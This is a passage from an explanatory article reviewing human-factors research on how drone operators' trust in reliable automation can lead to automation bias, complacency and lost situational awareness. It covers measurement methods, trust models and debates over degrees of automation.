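# Automation bias and situational awareness in drone operators

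## What does a drone operator supervise, and what do trust, automation bias and situational awareness mean?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour what an automated system reports, or fails to report, over other available evidence. Early research on it dealt mostly with aircraft cockpits, but the concern now extends to operators of unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones), which are aircraft with no pilot on board that someone flies or supervises remotely. Much of an operator's job is watching software fly the aircraft. Operators who come to trust the software may stop checking it and lose situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on and what will happen next.

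For example, a small battery-powered drone might patrol the fence of an airfield at dusk. The operator sits in a cabin with a map of the drone's position and the waypoints ahead of it, a video feed from its camera, and gauges for battery charge, wind and radio signal. Software flies the route, compares the battery charge with the distance home, scans the video for people, and raises an alert when it detects a problem. The operator can redirect the drone at any moment but on most evenings has no reason to. The gauges, video and map positions are the raw data the operator can use to check whether an alert, or the lack of one, is correct.

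In theory, trust lowers awareness by reducing how much operators check the raw data. After fifty uneventful patrols, an operator trusts the software more, checks the data less, and is less aware of the situation, so they are badly placed to notice when the software gets something wrong. A suspicious operator should check more and therefore know more. Any of these steps could fail. For example, an operator may trust the system and still check it, or check it and take nothing in.

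The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed the most widely used account of situational awareness. At a workshop recorded in the US National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), Endsley said decades of research show that operators overseeing more reliable automation are less likely to be aware of critical information and able to take over. This doesn't establish how much of the loss occurs because operators trust the automation more and check it less.

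### Flying through a screen

A pilot on board can feel the airframe shake, hear the engine change and look out of another window, and the aircraft responds to the controls almost at once. An operator on the ground usually has no motion cues and little or no sound, and the radio link delays both the video and the operator's commands. Most of the problems Endsley listed at the National Academies workshop concerned vision. The sensors give a very narrow view, often point away from the direction of flight and return poor imagery, and operators struggle to work out where the aircraft is and which way it faces. Endsley also showed US Air Force data in which unmanned aircraft had six times the mishap rate of manned ones, with human factors a significant source of the mishaps. That ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the remote cockpit, because the aircraft differ in other ways too. Several cameras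 and a wider field of view can restore some of the lost visual information.

Remote operators therefore get almost all their information about the aircraft from the displays. A pilot on board may feel an engine failing before reading any gauge, but a remote operator who does not look at the gauge may have no other warning.

*A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness*, by Drury, Riek and Rackliffe of the US research organisation MITRE, lists what an operator has to learn from those displays. The researchers observed and interviewed drone operators and flew four drones of their own. Operators need to know where the aircraft is, and where it will be shortly, in relation to points on the ground, terrain, other aircraft and any target. They also need to know the weather nearby and the aircraft's health, other settings, mission and progress. Finally, they need a mental model of the aircraft's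 programming. For example, an operator who knows that a drone flies home by itself when it loses contact can guess where it is heading when that happens.

The last item on the list is how much the drone can be trusted, meaning the probability that it will carry out commands correctly and send back accurate data. This complicates the chain a little, because if awareness includes knowing how reliable the system is, an operator with misplaced trust already has a gap in awareness before skipping any checks.

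### Who decides, and when

An operator can control a drone in several ways and may use more than one in a single flight. Under manual control, the operator steers, and the software at most steadies the aircraft. When each action requires approval, the software proposes a turn or a new route and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under supervisory control, the operator sets goals, the software carries them out without approval for each action, and the operator watches and steps in when needed.

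Drury and colleagues observed trainee operators of the Desert Hawk, a seven-pound drone with a four-foot wingspan. It usually flies itself from waypoint to waypoint, but the operator can give it new waypoints from a laptop during the flight or take over and steer it remotely. A separate monitor shows the video. On training flights, one person supervised the mission while another watched the sensor picture, so the raw data from even one small drone were split between two people.

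For automation bias, the important difference between approval and supervision is what happens if the operator does nothing. Under approval, the system doesn't act, and the operator gets at least one prompt to look at the evidence before each action. The danger is that the operator will say yes out of habit. Under supervision, the action goes ahead, so an observer can't tell whether the operator agreed to it or wasn't paying attention. Neither form is more automated in every respect. The patrol software, for example, might fly without asking but still need permission to leave the route. One participant at the National Academies workshop objected on similar grounds to putting automation on a single scale, saying that this oversimplifies how systems differ.

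### Situational awareness and how researchers measure it

Endsley divides situational awareness (also called "situation awareness") into three levels. Level 1 is perception. On the airfield patrol, the operator reads that the battery is at 40 per cent and that the wind has strengthened and changed direction. Level 2 is comprehension. The operator understands that the drone must now fly home against the wind, so the same charge will not take it as far. Level 3 is projection. The operator predicts that the drone will not reach the landing strip if it flies the last two legs of its route.

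An operator can have the first level of situational awareness without the others, or know a lot about one thing and nothing about another. Drury and colleagues describe an operator who knows exactly where the drone is over the ground but does not realise it is about to hit another drone. Rating that operator's awareness as "good" or "poor" overall would hide the problem.

The standard test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised. An experimenter freezes a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks about the situation at that instant. On the patrol, the experimenter might ask what the battery charge is, whether the aircraft is using more power than planned and at which waypoint it must turn back. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulation's true state.

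*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes one such test in a flight simulator. Participants answered 38 written questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each, turning to the right to write so that they could not see the flight displays. The experimenters chose the freeze points in advance, at the end of each part of the flight, and added up the correct answers to give one score. Both choices make the test easier to run, but a participant who notices the pattern can prepare for a freeze, and the single score doesn't show whether someone misread a gauge or read it correctly and drew the wrong conclusion.

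Such choices affect the results. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. They report that SAGAT detected the expected difference in awareness in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies. Among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate analysis by level or question, it did so in 94 per cent. The figure was 64 per cent for the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which asks questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. All these percentages rest on the assumption that the expected differences existed. One of the main comparisons of the two methods, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), is by Endsley, who invented SAGAT and so is not a neutral party.

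SAGAT has weaknesses that matter for drones. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) points out that a wrong answer may reflect poor memory, because the screens are blank during the questions. An operator who never memorises the battery charge, because the gauge is always available, would score badly but might still fly safely. However, a meta-analysis cited by Moens and colleagues found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. There is little evidence on whether the test gives consistent results. Reviews also disagree on whether the freezes disturb the task, although none of the 11 studies in one comparison found that they harmed performance or raised workload.

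The researcher also chooses the questions, and so decides beforehand what awareness consists of. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, which deals with cars, raises this concern about earlier tests of drivers. Some critics doubt the concept itself. One, quoted by Moens and colleagues, calls it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". SAGAT scores for drone operators also have to come from simulators, because researchers can't freeze a real patrol in mid-air.

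The alternatives have worse problems for studying trust. Self-ratings are easy to collect, but Moens and colleagues found that they mostly fail to match SAGAT scores and seem to reflect confidence and workload. An operator who trusts the software too much may well feel well informed, and so report high awareness. Eye tracking shows where an operator looked, which is evidence of perception at best, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that people can look directly at something without taking it in. Good performance is also an unreliable sign of awareness, because when the software flies well, a patrol can go perfectly even if the operator doesn't know where the aircraft is. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

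### Trust and what people do with it

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, here the automation, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It distinguishes trust from behaviour. A person's beliefs about the system influence their trust, which influences what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow.

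Lee and See call the resulting behaviour "reliance". Other researchers use that word only for not intervening while no alert sounds, and call acting on an alert "compliance". "Dependence" is a convenient word for both.

Operators' trust in automation often does not match how much they depend on it. An operator may trust the route planner but steer by hand because setting up a new route would take too long. Another may distrust the battery monitor but leave it unchecked for ten minutes because a radio call needs an answer. An experimenter therefore cannot infer trust from a neglected gauge, or use a trust questionnaire alone to determine how often an operator checks the gauge, so a study of how trust affects monitoring must measure both.

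Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the automation is in the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". In everyday speech, "distrust" means any low level of trust, including an operator's wariness of an unreliable drone, which may be well calibrated. The difference matters when someone claims that distrust makes operators more alert, because the claim could refer to either kind.

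Operators also need to calibrate their trust to each function separately. On the patrol, the autopilot may hold its course almost perfectly while the software that looks for people often makes mistakes. An operator with one general feeling of trust in "the system" will trust the autopilot too little or the detection software too much. Lee and See call the ability to tell such functions apart functional specificity. They use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. An operator whose trust barely changes when the detection software gets much worse in fog has poor resolution.

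Poorly calibrated trust can lead to misuse, which is depending on automation too much, or disuse, which is neglecting it or using it too little. Parasuraman and Riley set out these terms in 1997. Lee and See illustrate both problems with examples from outside drone operation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

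Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often occur because designers ignore how rare the event is. Suppose an intruder appears in one of every thousand video scans, and the patrol software spots every intruder but also raises an alert on one empty scan in a hundred. A thousand scans then produce about eleven alerts, ten of them false. The software classifies about 99 per cent of scans correctly, but an operator who judges it by its alerts will find it wrong most of the time.

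### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error happens when the automation gives no warning and the operator assumes all is well and fails to act. Suppose the patrol software calculates the battery reserve from the morning's wind forecast. The wind has since changed and the drone can no longer get home from the far corner of the airfield, but no alert appears. The battery and wind gauges would reveal the problem, but the operator does not check them and lets the flight continue.

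A commission error happens when the operator follows a wrong recommendation. For example, the software labels a shape by the fence as a person and advises leaving the route to circle it. The video shows a loose tarpaulin, but the operator accepts the advice, and nobody watches the main gate for several minutes.

Both cases can fairly be called bias because the contrary evidence was on the screen. If the video had been too dark to show anything, following the advice would have been unlucky but perhaps sensible. Bias does not always cause harm, since an operator who accepts every recommendation without checking will still be right whenever the software is.

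Complacency means checking the automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Researchers have often inferred it from missed or slowly detected failures. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note the objection that this is somewhat circular, because it defines the behaviour partly by its supposed result. By this measure, an operator who checks far too rarely would count as vigilant if nothing failed. Researchers can instead compare how often someone checks with an optimal rate, but they then have to decide what that rate is. Rarely checking a battery monitor may be reasonable if the monitor almost never fails and a crash would hurt no one.

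Merritt and colleagues also treat complacency as distinct from trust, since a heavy workload can pull an operator's attention away from a system they do not trust much. They surveyed 475 people online about their attitudes to automation and how often they would check it in imagined situations. Attitudes to monitoring predicted how often people said they would check, even after accounting for their general tendency to trust machines. This supports the distinction, but it does not show how drone operators behave, because the respondents were members of the public describing what they would do.

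Researchers disagree about how distinct complacency and automation bias are. Some treat them as two forms of the same misuse, because in both the operator pays too little attention to the raw data. The battery case fits this view well, since it was an omission error caused by not looking. The tarpaulin case is harder to fit, because that operator may have looked straight at the video and still believed the label. An eye tracker would then record adequate checking, and the fault would lie in how the operator weighed the evidence. Defenders of a single concept can reply that the operator looked without paying attention, and eye-movement records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

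## How does trust in a reliable system turn into automation bias?

After a run of uneventful patrols, checking the software's battery estimate against the gauges feels like wasted effort, and an operator who stops checking may never discover that an estimate was wrong. If the drone returns with far less charge than the software predicted, that operator sees a normal landing and counts the patrol as another success. The operator's trust in the software keeps rising, partly because of patrols on which nobody checked the estimate.

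Some faults break this loop without anyone checking, since a drone that comes down in a field is hard to miss. But the loop lets quieter faults go unnoticed, such as a bad battery estimate on a night when there was charge to spare, or the detection software missing an intruder who left without doing any damage. Noticing those faults could have warned the operator with little harm done.

### How trust grows

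*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) tested a mathematical model of this growth on data from 39 people who each supervised four simulated drones. The participants steered the drones with a joystick and searched the drones' images for threats, but could see the display for only one task at a time. An automatic threat detector with a reliability of 70, 80 or 90 per cent helped them with the search. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

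In the model, trust is a number between 0 and 1, equal to α / (α + β). The starting values of α and β reflect the person's attitude before the first trial. Each success of the automation adds a fixed amount, w<sub>s</sub>, to α, and each failure adds another amount, w<sub>f</sub>, to β. For most participants, w<sub>f</sub> was larger than w<sub>s</sub>, so failures weighed more heavily than successes.

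Guo and Yang use a w<sub>s</sub> of 20 and a w<sub>f</sub> of 50 in an illustration. With those values, if α is 60 and β is 40, trust is 0.60. One success would raise it to 0.67, and one failure would lower it to 0.40. After much more experience, α might be 600 and β 400. Trust is still 0.60, but a success now raises it only to 0.61 and a failure lowers it only to 0.57. A late failure therefore corrects an operator's trust much less than an early one.

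The model's predictions had an average error of 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. It didn't fit some participants whose trust swung up and down throughout, or four who reported very low trust almost all the time, regardless of how the drones performed.

Guo and Yang's model assumes that people learn at once whether the automation succeeded, which they list as a limitation. An operator who has stopped checking will often not find out right away. With the same weights, someone who sees every failure of a 90 per cent reliable system ends up with trust of about 0.78. Someone who notices only one in five of those failures, and counts the rest as successes, ends up at about 0.95. If trust is read as an estimate of reliability, the first person trusts the system too little and the second too much.

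In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was correctly identified by 34 per cent of participants, and the false alarm by 67 per cent. Trust rose among people who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did.

Everyone monitored equally reliable feeds, so the automation's actual reliability can't explain why trust moved in opposite directions. However, the experimenters did not decide who would notice the failures, and the people who noticed may have been warier or more attentive from the start. The difference in detection rates also comes from just one false alarm and one miss, though it makes sense that more people caught the false alarm, since only the alarm prompted them to look.

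Trust can grow even when the automation is often wrong. In *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) had 75 people do a tracking task while monitoring a second task, using alerts that were 70 per cent reliable. Over three sessions, trust based on the system's performance increased and participants looked at the monitored task less, although this was not a drone task.

### When it is sensible to stop checking

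Checking the gauges less often is not necessarily a mistake, because it gives the operator more time to watch the video. The following example uses invented numbers to show the difference between sensible and excessive trust.

Let p be the chance of a fault in some interval, say ten minutes of flight. Let d be the chance that a check would find the fault, L the loss that finding it would avoid, and c the cost of the check in time and attention. Checking pays when

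p × d × L > c.

The operator has to estimate p from experience. Suppose the operator starts with no idea how reliable the software is and treats every possible fault rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a "uniform prior"). After n intervals without a fault, the estimated chance of a fault in the next interval is 1/(n + 2). With d = 0.9, L = 100 and c = 1, the value of a check falls like this:

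| Fault-free intervals (n) | Estimated chance of a fault (p) | Expected gain from a check (p × d × L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 45 |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 1 in 52 | 1.7 |
| 88 | 1 in 90 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 1 in 202 | 0.4 |

At n = 88, the expected gain from checking only equals the expected loss from looking away, so checking is no longer worthwhile. An operator who stops checking at that point trusts the software and has good reason to. A busy operator would stop earlier. For example, if a radio call triples the loss from looking away, checking stops being worthwhile at n = 28, although the operator trusts the software no more than before.

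The same reasoning leads to bias if the operator uses the wrong value of L. Suppose the patrol route now crosses a busy road, so that the loss from a crash would be 1,000 instead of 100. Checking would then be worthwhile until n = 898. An operator who still thinks of the loss as 100 stops checking 810 intervals too soon.

A change in conditions causes a similar problem. If all 88 fault-free intervals were on calm evenings, they are weak evidence of how well the software estimates battery reserve in a gale. Suppose faults occur in one interval in twenty in strong wind. A check is then worth 4.5 times the effort it takes. An operator who relies on the calm-weather record is reasoning as before, so they notice nothing different and think the check is barely worth making.

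In the formula, n should also count only intervals that the operator has good reason to believe were fault-free. Once the checks stop, n should stay at about 88. An operator who keeps counting unchecked intervals as successes may reach 200, and by then even a visible fault would not justify checking again. One fault in 201 intervals gives an estimate of 2/203, which makes a check worth only 0.9. People probably react more strongly to a fault than that, since failures weighed heavily for most of Guo and Yang's participants.

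The formula doesn't count what the operator learns from a check, which is one reason to keep making occasional checks after n = 88. A spot check may not be worthwhile for that night's patrol alone, but it can reveal that the software has got worse, which is useful to know on every later patrol.

### How attention links complacency and bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's widely cited *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) argues that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. In their account, a reliable system, a heavy workload and the operator's own attitudes can all make the operator more inclined to rely on the automation. The operator then gives less attention to the raw data. While the automation is right, this has no bad consequences, which strengthens the inclination. When the automation is wrong, the operator may make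 an omission or commission error. If the operator notices the error, the inclination weakens.

Parasuraman and Manzey can treat complacency and bias together because, in this account, looking at the tarpaulin without examining it is the same kind of failure as never looking at the battery gauge. They also found that bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. An instruction such as "Leave the route and circle this point" would therefore be riskier than "there is a shape by the fence".

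It is less clear how much of this is due to trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts two views. In Parasuraman and Manzey's view, too much trust produces the bias. In the other, developed by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, people use automation as a shortcut because thinking takes effort, and they may do so without believing that the machine knows better.

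Skitka's results suggest that each view fits some cases. When the contradicting data were easy to see, people who believed in the superiority of computers were much more likely to follow wrong recommendations. When the data took more effort to find, that belief was only weakly related to these errors. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly distinguish "weak" automation bias, where someone doesn't consult the contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, where someone knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. Trust seems to explain the strong form better than the weak one, since an operator who never opens the wind display may simply be saving effort.

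An operator doesn't have to be busy to show automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in people doing a single task, such as examining scans for cancer. Competing tasks may make the problem worse, but they can't be the whole cause.

### What a missed failure proves

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were too quick to infer complacency from missed failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes them: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". An operator with several displays has to divide attention between them, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. For example, if the best schedule is to read the battery gauge every ten minutes and a fault is visible for only three, an operator who follows the schedule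 perfectly will miss seven such faults in ten on average.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to find the best monitoring schedule for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. They assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored in a way that incurred higher penalties, which supports the charge of complacency. But the best schedule in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the illustration above, a more reliable system should be checked less often. Whether an operator counts as complacent can therefore depend on which model the researcher uses.

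Moray and Inagaki's objection also affects how to read Bailey and Scerbo's *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007). In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As the system became more reliable, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Monitoring also declined as participants gained experience with the system, and it was poorer when the displays demanded more thought. Part of the research tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions, a failure rate closer to that of real equipment than one every few minutes.

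These results fit the idea that trust reduces monitoring, but a more reliable system also fails less often, and people are bad at spotting rare events even when they don't particularly trust the system. The dissertation behind the paper, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), provides somewhat more direct evidence. Participants who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it monitored worse overall. This is still a correlation, though, and the participants were flying by hand instead of supervising a drone.

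Foroughi and colleagues' experiment has an advantage because they recorded eye movements. People who detected the failures looked at the centre feed for longer at a time and returned to it more often, so attention probably made a difference. The others weren't necessarily complacent, because with two errors in 40 minutes and three feeds to watch, looking often enough to catch both might not have been worth the effort.

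### Following a wrong checklist

The best-known example of people following bad automated advice comes from crewed aviation. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied airline crews handling a simulated engine fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, although cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Seventy-five per cent followed it, while 25 per cent made the same mistake with a paper checklist.

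The difference is large, but it probably comes from a small number of crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a simulation in which twelve airline crews flew a four-leg trip with either a paper checklist or one of two electronic versions. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, and the other marked completed items automatically. If the engine-fire results come from this simulation, as seems likely, and four crews used each checklist, the percentages compare three of four crews with one of four.

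The study also varied the checklist, not the crews' trust in it. Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when a procedure, including one done from memory, becomes more automatic. Working from memory involves no machine to trust, so habit may account for some of the effect.

A separate simulator study casts further doubt on the role of trust. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that experimenters reminded pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, then had a cockpit alerting system announce a false engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards, they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They therefore did not act on a considered belief that the alert was sufficient.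 They may have trusted it in a less deliberate way, or the word "fire" may have triggered a drilled response.

### When higher reliability does not raise trust

All of this assumes that a more reliable system earns more trust. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested this on 22 qualified US Army drone operators and mostly failed to confirm it. The operators controlled the sensors of a simulated Gray Eagle, a large military drone, for a 60-minute mission. Their main job was to search for a high-value target in an area busy with civilians. An automated aid also alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny that each vehicle was there. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for half the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other half, and its errors were false alarms.

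Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. The researchers had expected a large effect of about one standard deviation but found one of less than 0.2. They had designed the experiment to produce high and low trust for use in later research, and they concluded that the method did not work without modification.

Some of the other results point the opposite way. Operators with the more accurate aid were more likely to agree that it analysed problems consistently and that they believed it over themselves when uncertain. Trust in the accurate aid was also higher in a statistical model that took fatigue into account, especially among the most tired operators. These findings deserve less weight than the questionnaires because the first two each rest on a single question, and splitting 22 people by accuracy and by three levels of fatigue leaves only three or four in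 each group on average.

The small sample weakens the negative result too. The researchers planned to recruit 34 operators, but the pandemic stopped recruitment early. With eleven people per group, an observed effect of 0.2 is compatible with a true effect from about −0.6 to 1.0, so the expected effect is barely within that range. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which performance was among the strongest influences on trust, and one experiment of this size can't overturn that finding.

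It does suggest that there are more steps between reliability and trust than the simple account implies. The operators seem to have noticed that one aid was more consistent, yet this barely affected their overall trust after an hour. They also had to verify every alert, so they saw the aid's false alarms and could build up few of the unchecked successes that feed the loop. The gap between the aids may also have been too small, since earlier experiments that Wilson and colleagues used as a guide compared systems as far apart as 100 and 60 per cent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reports that most people keep using automation as long as its errors are predictable and stay at or below roughly 30 per cent, and neither Army aid exceeded that limit.

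Even a successful manipulation of trust might not have changed what the operators did, because people's dependence on automation doesn't always match their trust in it. Drnec and colleagues note that people are particularly likely to rely on automation they distrust when their workload is high. In a later report from the same Army laboratory as Wilson's, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) write that it remains unclear how closely the trust people report matches their use of automation.

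## Why would automation bias lower situational awareness?

Suppose the patrol drone passes behind a row of hangars and its radio signal starts to fade. The software's status line still reads "link normal" because it averages the signal over the last few minutes. A gauge on the same screen shows the drop, but the operator doesn't look at it because the status line has been right for months.

An operator who skips one check of the signal strength can lose some awareness at all three levels. At the level of perception, they don't know that the signal has halved. At the level of comprehension, they accept the status line and believe that the link is secure. At the level of projection, they expect the drone to continue to the next waypoint. When the link drops, the drone turns for home as programmed. The operator sees it leave its route for no apparent reason and may waste a minute looking for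 a fault in the autopilot.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) make the general point in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that perception guides the two higher levels of situational awareness, so a failure of perception affects both. But comprehension can also fail when perception is fine.

### Not looking, and looking without taking in

Three hypothetical operators have the same fading signal. Ana never looks at the gauge. Ben looks at it while thinking about a radio call and couldn't say afterwards what it showed. Carla correctly reads two bars out of five, but concludes the dip must be temporary because the status line is normal.

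An experimenter could freeze the simulation and ask how strong the signal is, whether contact is secure and what the drone will do next. Carla would get only the first answer right. Ana and Ben would probably get all three wrong, and the experimenter would need an eye tracker to tell them apart. All three have favoured the status line over the gauge, but making Carla look at the gauge more often might not help her, because she already knows how strong the signal is.

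The timing of the freeze also affects the results. If it had come five minutes earlier, with the drone in the open, all three would have correctly said that contact was secure. Ana still couldn't have given the exact signal strength, but her understanding and expectations would have looked fine. Automation bias mostly damages awareness of things that the automation gets wrong or leaves out. Researchers who question operators only while the automation is working may therefore find little damage, or even a benefit.

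### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who hand control to automation become slower to notice that something has gone wrong and less able to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

"Out of the loop" has a narrow and a broad meaning. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) uses the narrow one, in which drivers are "in" the loop when they both steer and monitor, "on" the loop when they only monitor, and "out" of it when they stop monitoring. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, use the broad one, which covers anyone who no longer controls the system directly. A drone operator under supervisory control is therefore out of the loop from take-off in the broad sense, but only after they stop watching in the narrow sense.

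Kaber and Endsley describe three roles that put people in this position: the supervisor; the monitor, who scans displays for a critical event; and the passive information processor, who follows what another controller is doing and accepts or rejects it. An operator on the airfield patrol might fill all three roles within ten minutes, and none of them requires the operator to work out the next move unaided.

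Approving the software's plans instead of making their own could reduce operators' awareness even if they don't trust the software. An operator who plans a route home by hand has to think about the wind, the battery and the distance, while one who approves a route drawn by the software only has to judge whether it looks reasonable. They may examine the route suspiciously and still understand less well why the drone is going that way.

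Gouraud and colleagues review some evidence from air traffic control that fits this explanation. Controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. In another study, passive controllers answered questions about the traffic more slowly, and recalled less of it as the traffic got heavier. Too much trust in an automated adviser does not obviously explain the first result, since the controllers were watching a recording.

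In the classic experiment, by Endsley and Kiris (1995), participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system (a program that recommends decisions), and the experimenters varied how much control the participants kept. Participants had lower situational awareness under automation, and low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the expert system failed. Intermediate levels of automation preserved awareness better than full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because participants shifted from active to passive processing.

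*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* interprets the experiment as showing that passive participants could still be aware of basic information while their comprehension suffered. That resembles Carla's case more than Ana's. This interpretation fits poorly with any theory in which people lose awareness only because they stop looking. However, the experiment compared amounts of automation, so it can't show how much trust contributed.

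### Does more automation mean less awareness?

If passivity is the problem, awareness should fall as automation takes over more of the work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the automation handles later stages of a task, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or when it leaves the person less to do within a stage.

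Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by result. It then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. A tau of +1 means that the outcome rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell every time, and 0 means that there was no consistent relationship.

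| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but with worse performance after the automation failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Endsley and Kiris's experiment fits the awareness part of the pattern well, with a tau of −0.84. Its tau for workload was 0, so a change in workload probably doesn't explain the loss of awareness.

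The average for awareness is much less certain than the one for routine performance. Awareness fell in five of the eleven experiments, showed no significant change in four and rose in two. The average only just reached statistical significance, and on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

A more serious problem with using the figure as evidence about automation bias is that the meta-analysis counted omission and commission errors as signs of low awareness, alongside direct tests such as SAGAT. Researchers use those same errors to identify automation bias. An experiment that contributed only these errors can't show that bias lowers awareness, because the same errors were used to measure both.

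The sharpest decline came when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Among the six experiments that included this change, tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends an action. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the exact figure should be given little weight.

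### The challenge from realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most of these experiments tested students on simplified tasks. Only four of the 18 tested anyone other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found a significant change as automation increased. Two of the three were drone studies, one on planning routes and the other on supervising several aircraft. In the route-planning study, more automation was associated with worse routine performance.

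A small study that finds "no significant change" is weak evidence that nothing changed. Still, the best-known statistical support for the lumberjack effect comes mostly from studies of people unlike trained drone operators, and the drone studies it includes don't show the loss of awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Situational awareness rose as automation increased, contrary to the prediction. The expected effects on workload and performance during failures did not appear.

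Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their best objection is that a valve in the plant stuck while the automated procedure system kept working. A working aid should help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice. The experiment resembles a drone motor fault that the software reports correctly, rather than the fading signal behind the hangars.

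They also object that awareness was measured by asking crews how important various plant readings were. A drone operator may know that signal strength matters behind a hangar without knowing that it has just halved. The crews' ratings of how out of the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern. Wickens and colleagues add that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews in each ordering of the conditions may have been too few to reveal a difference during failures.

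The reply comes from researchers defending their own model, but its objections about the valve and the awareness questions seem right. They weaken the evidence from the nuclear experiment, but there is still little evidence from skilled operators, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open.

### When the mind wanders

An operator can also lose track of the drone by daydreaming. If trust in the automation caused this, people should daydream more when the automation is more reliable. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested that prediction on 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of whom were familiar with the simulation.

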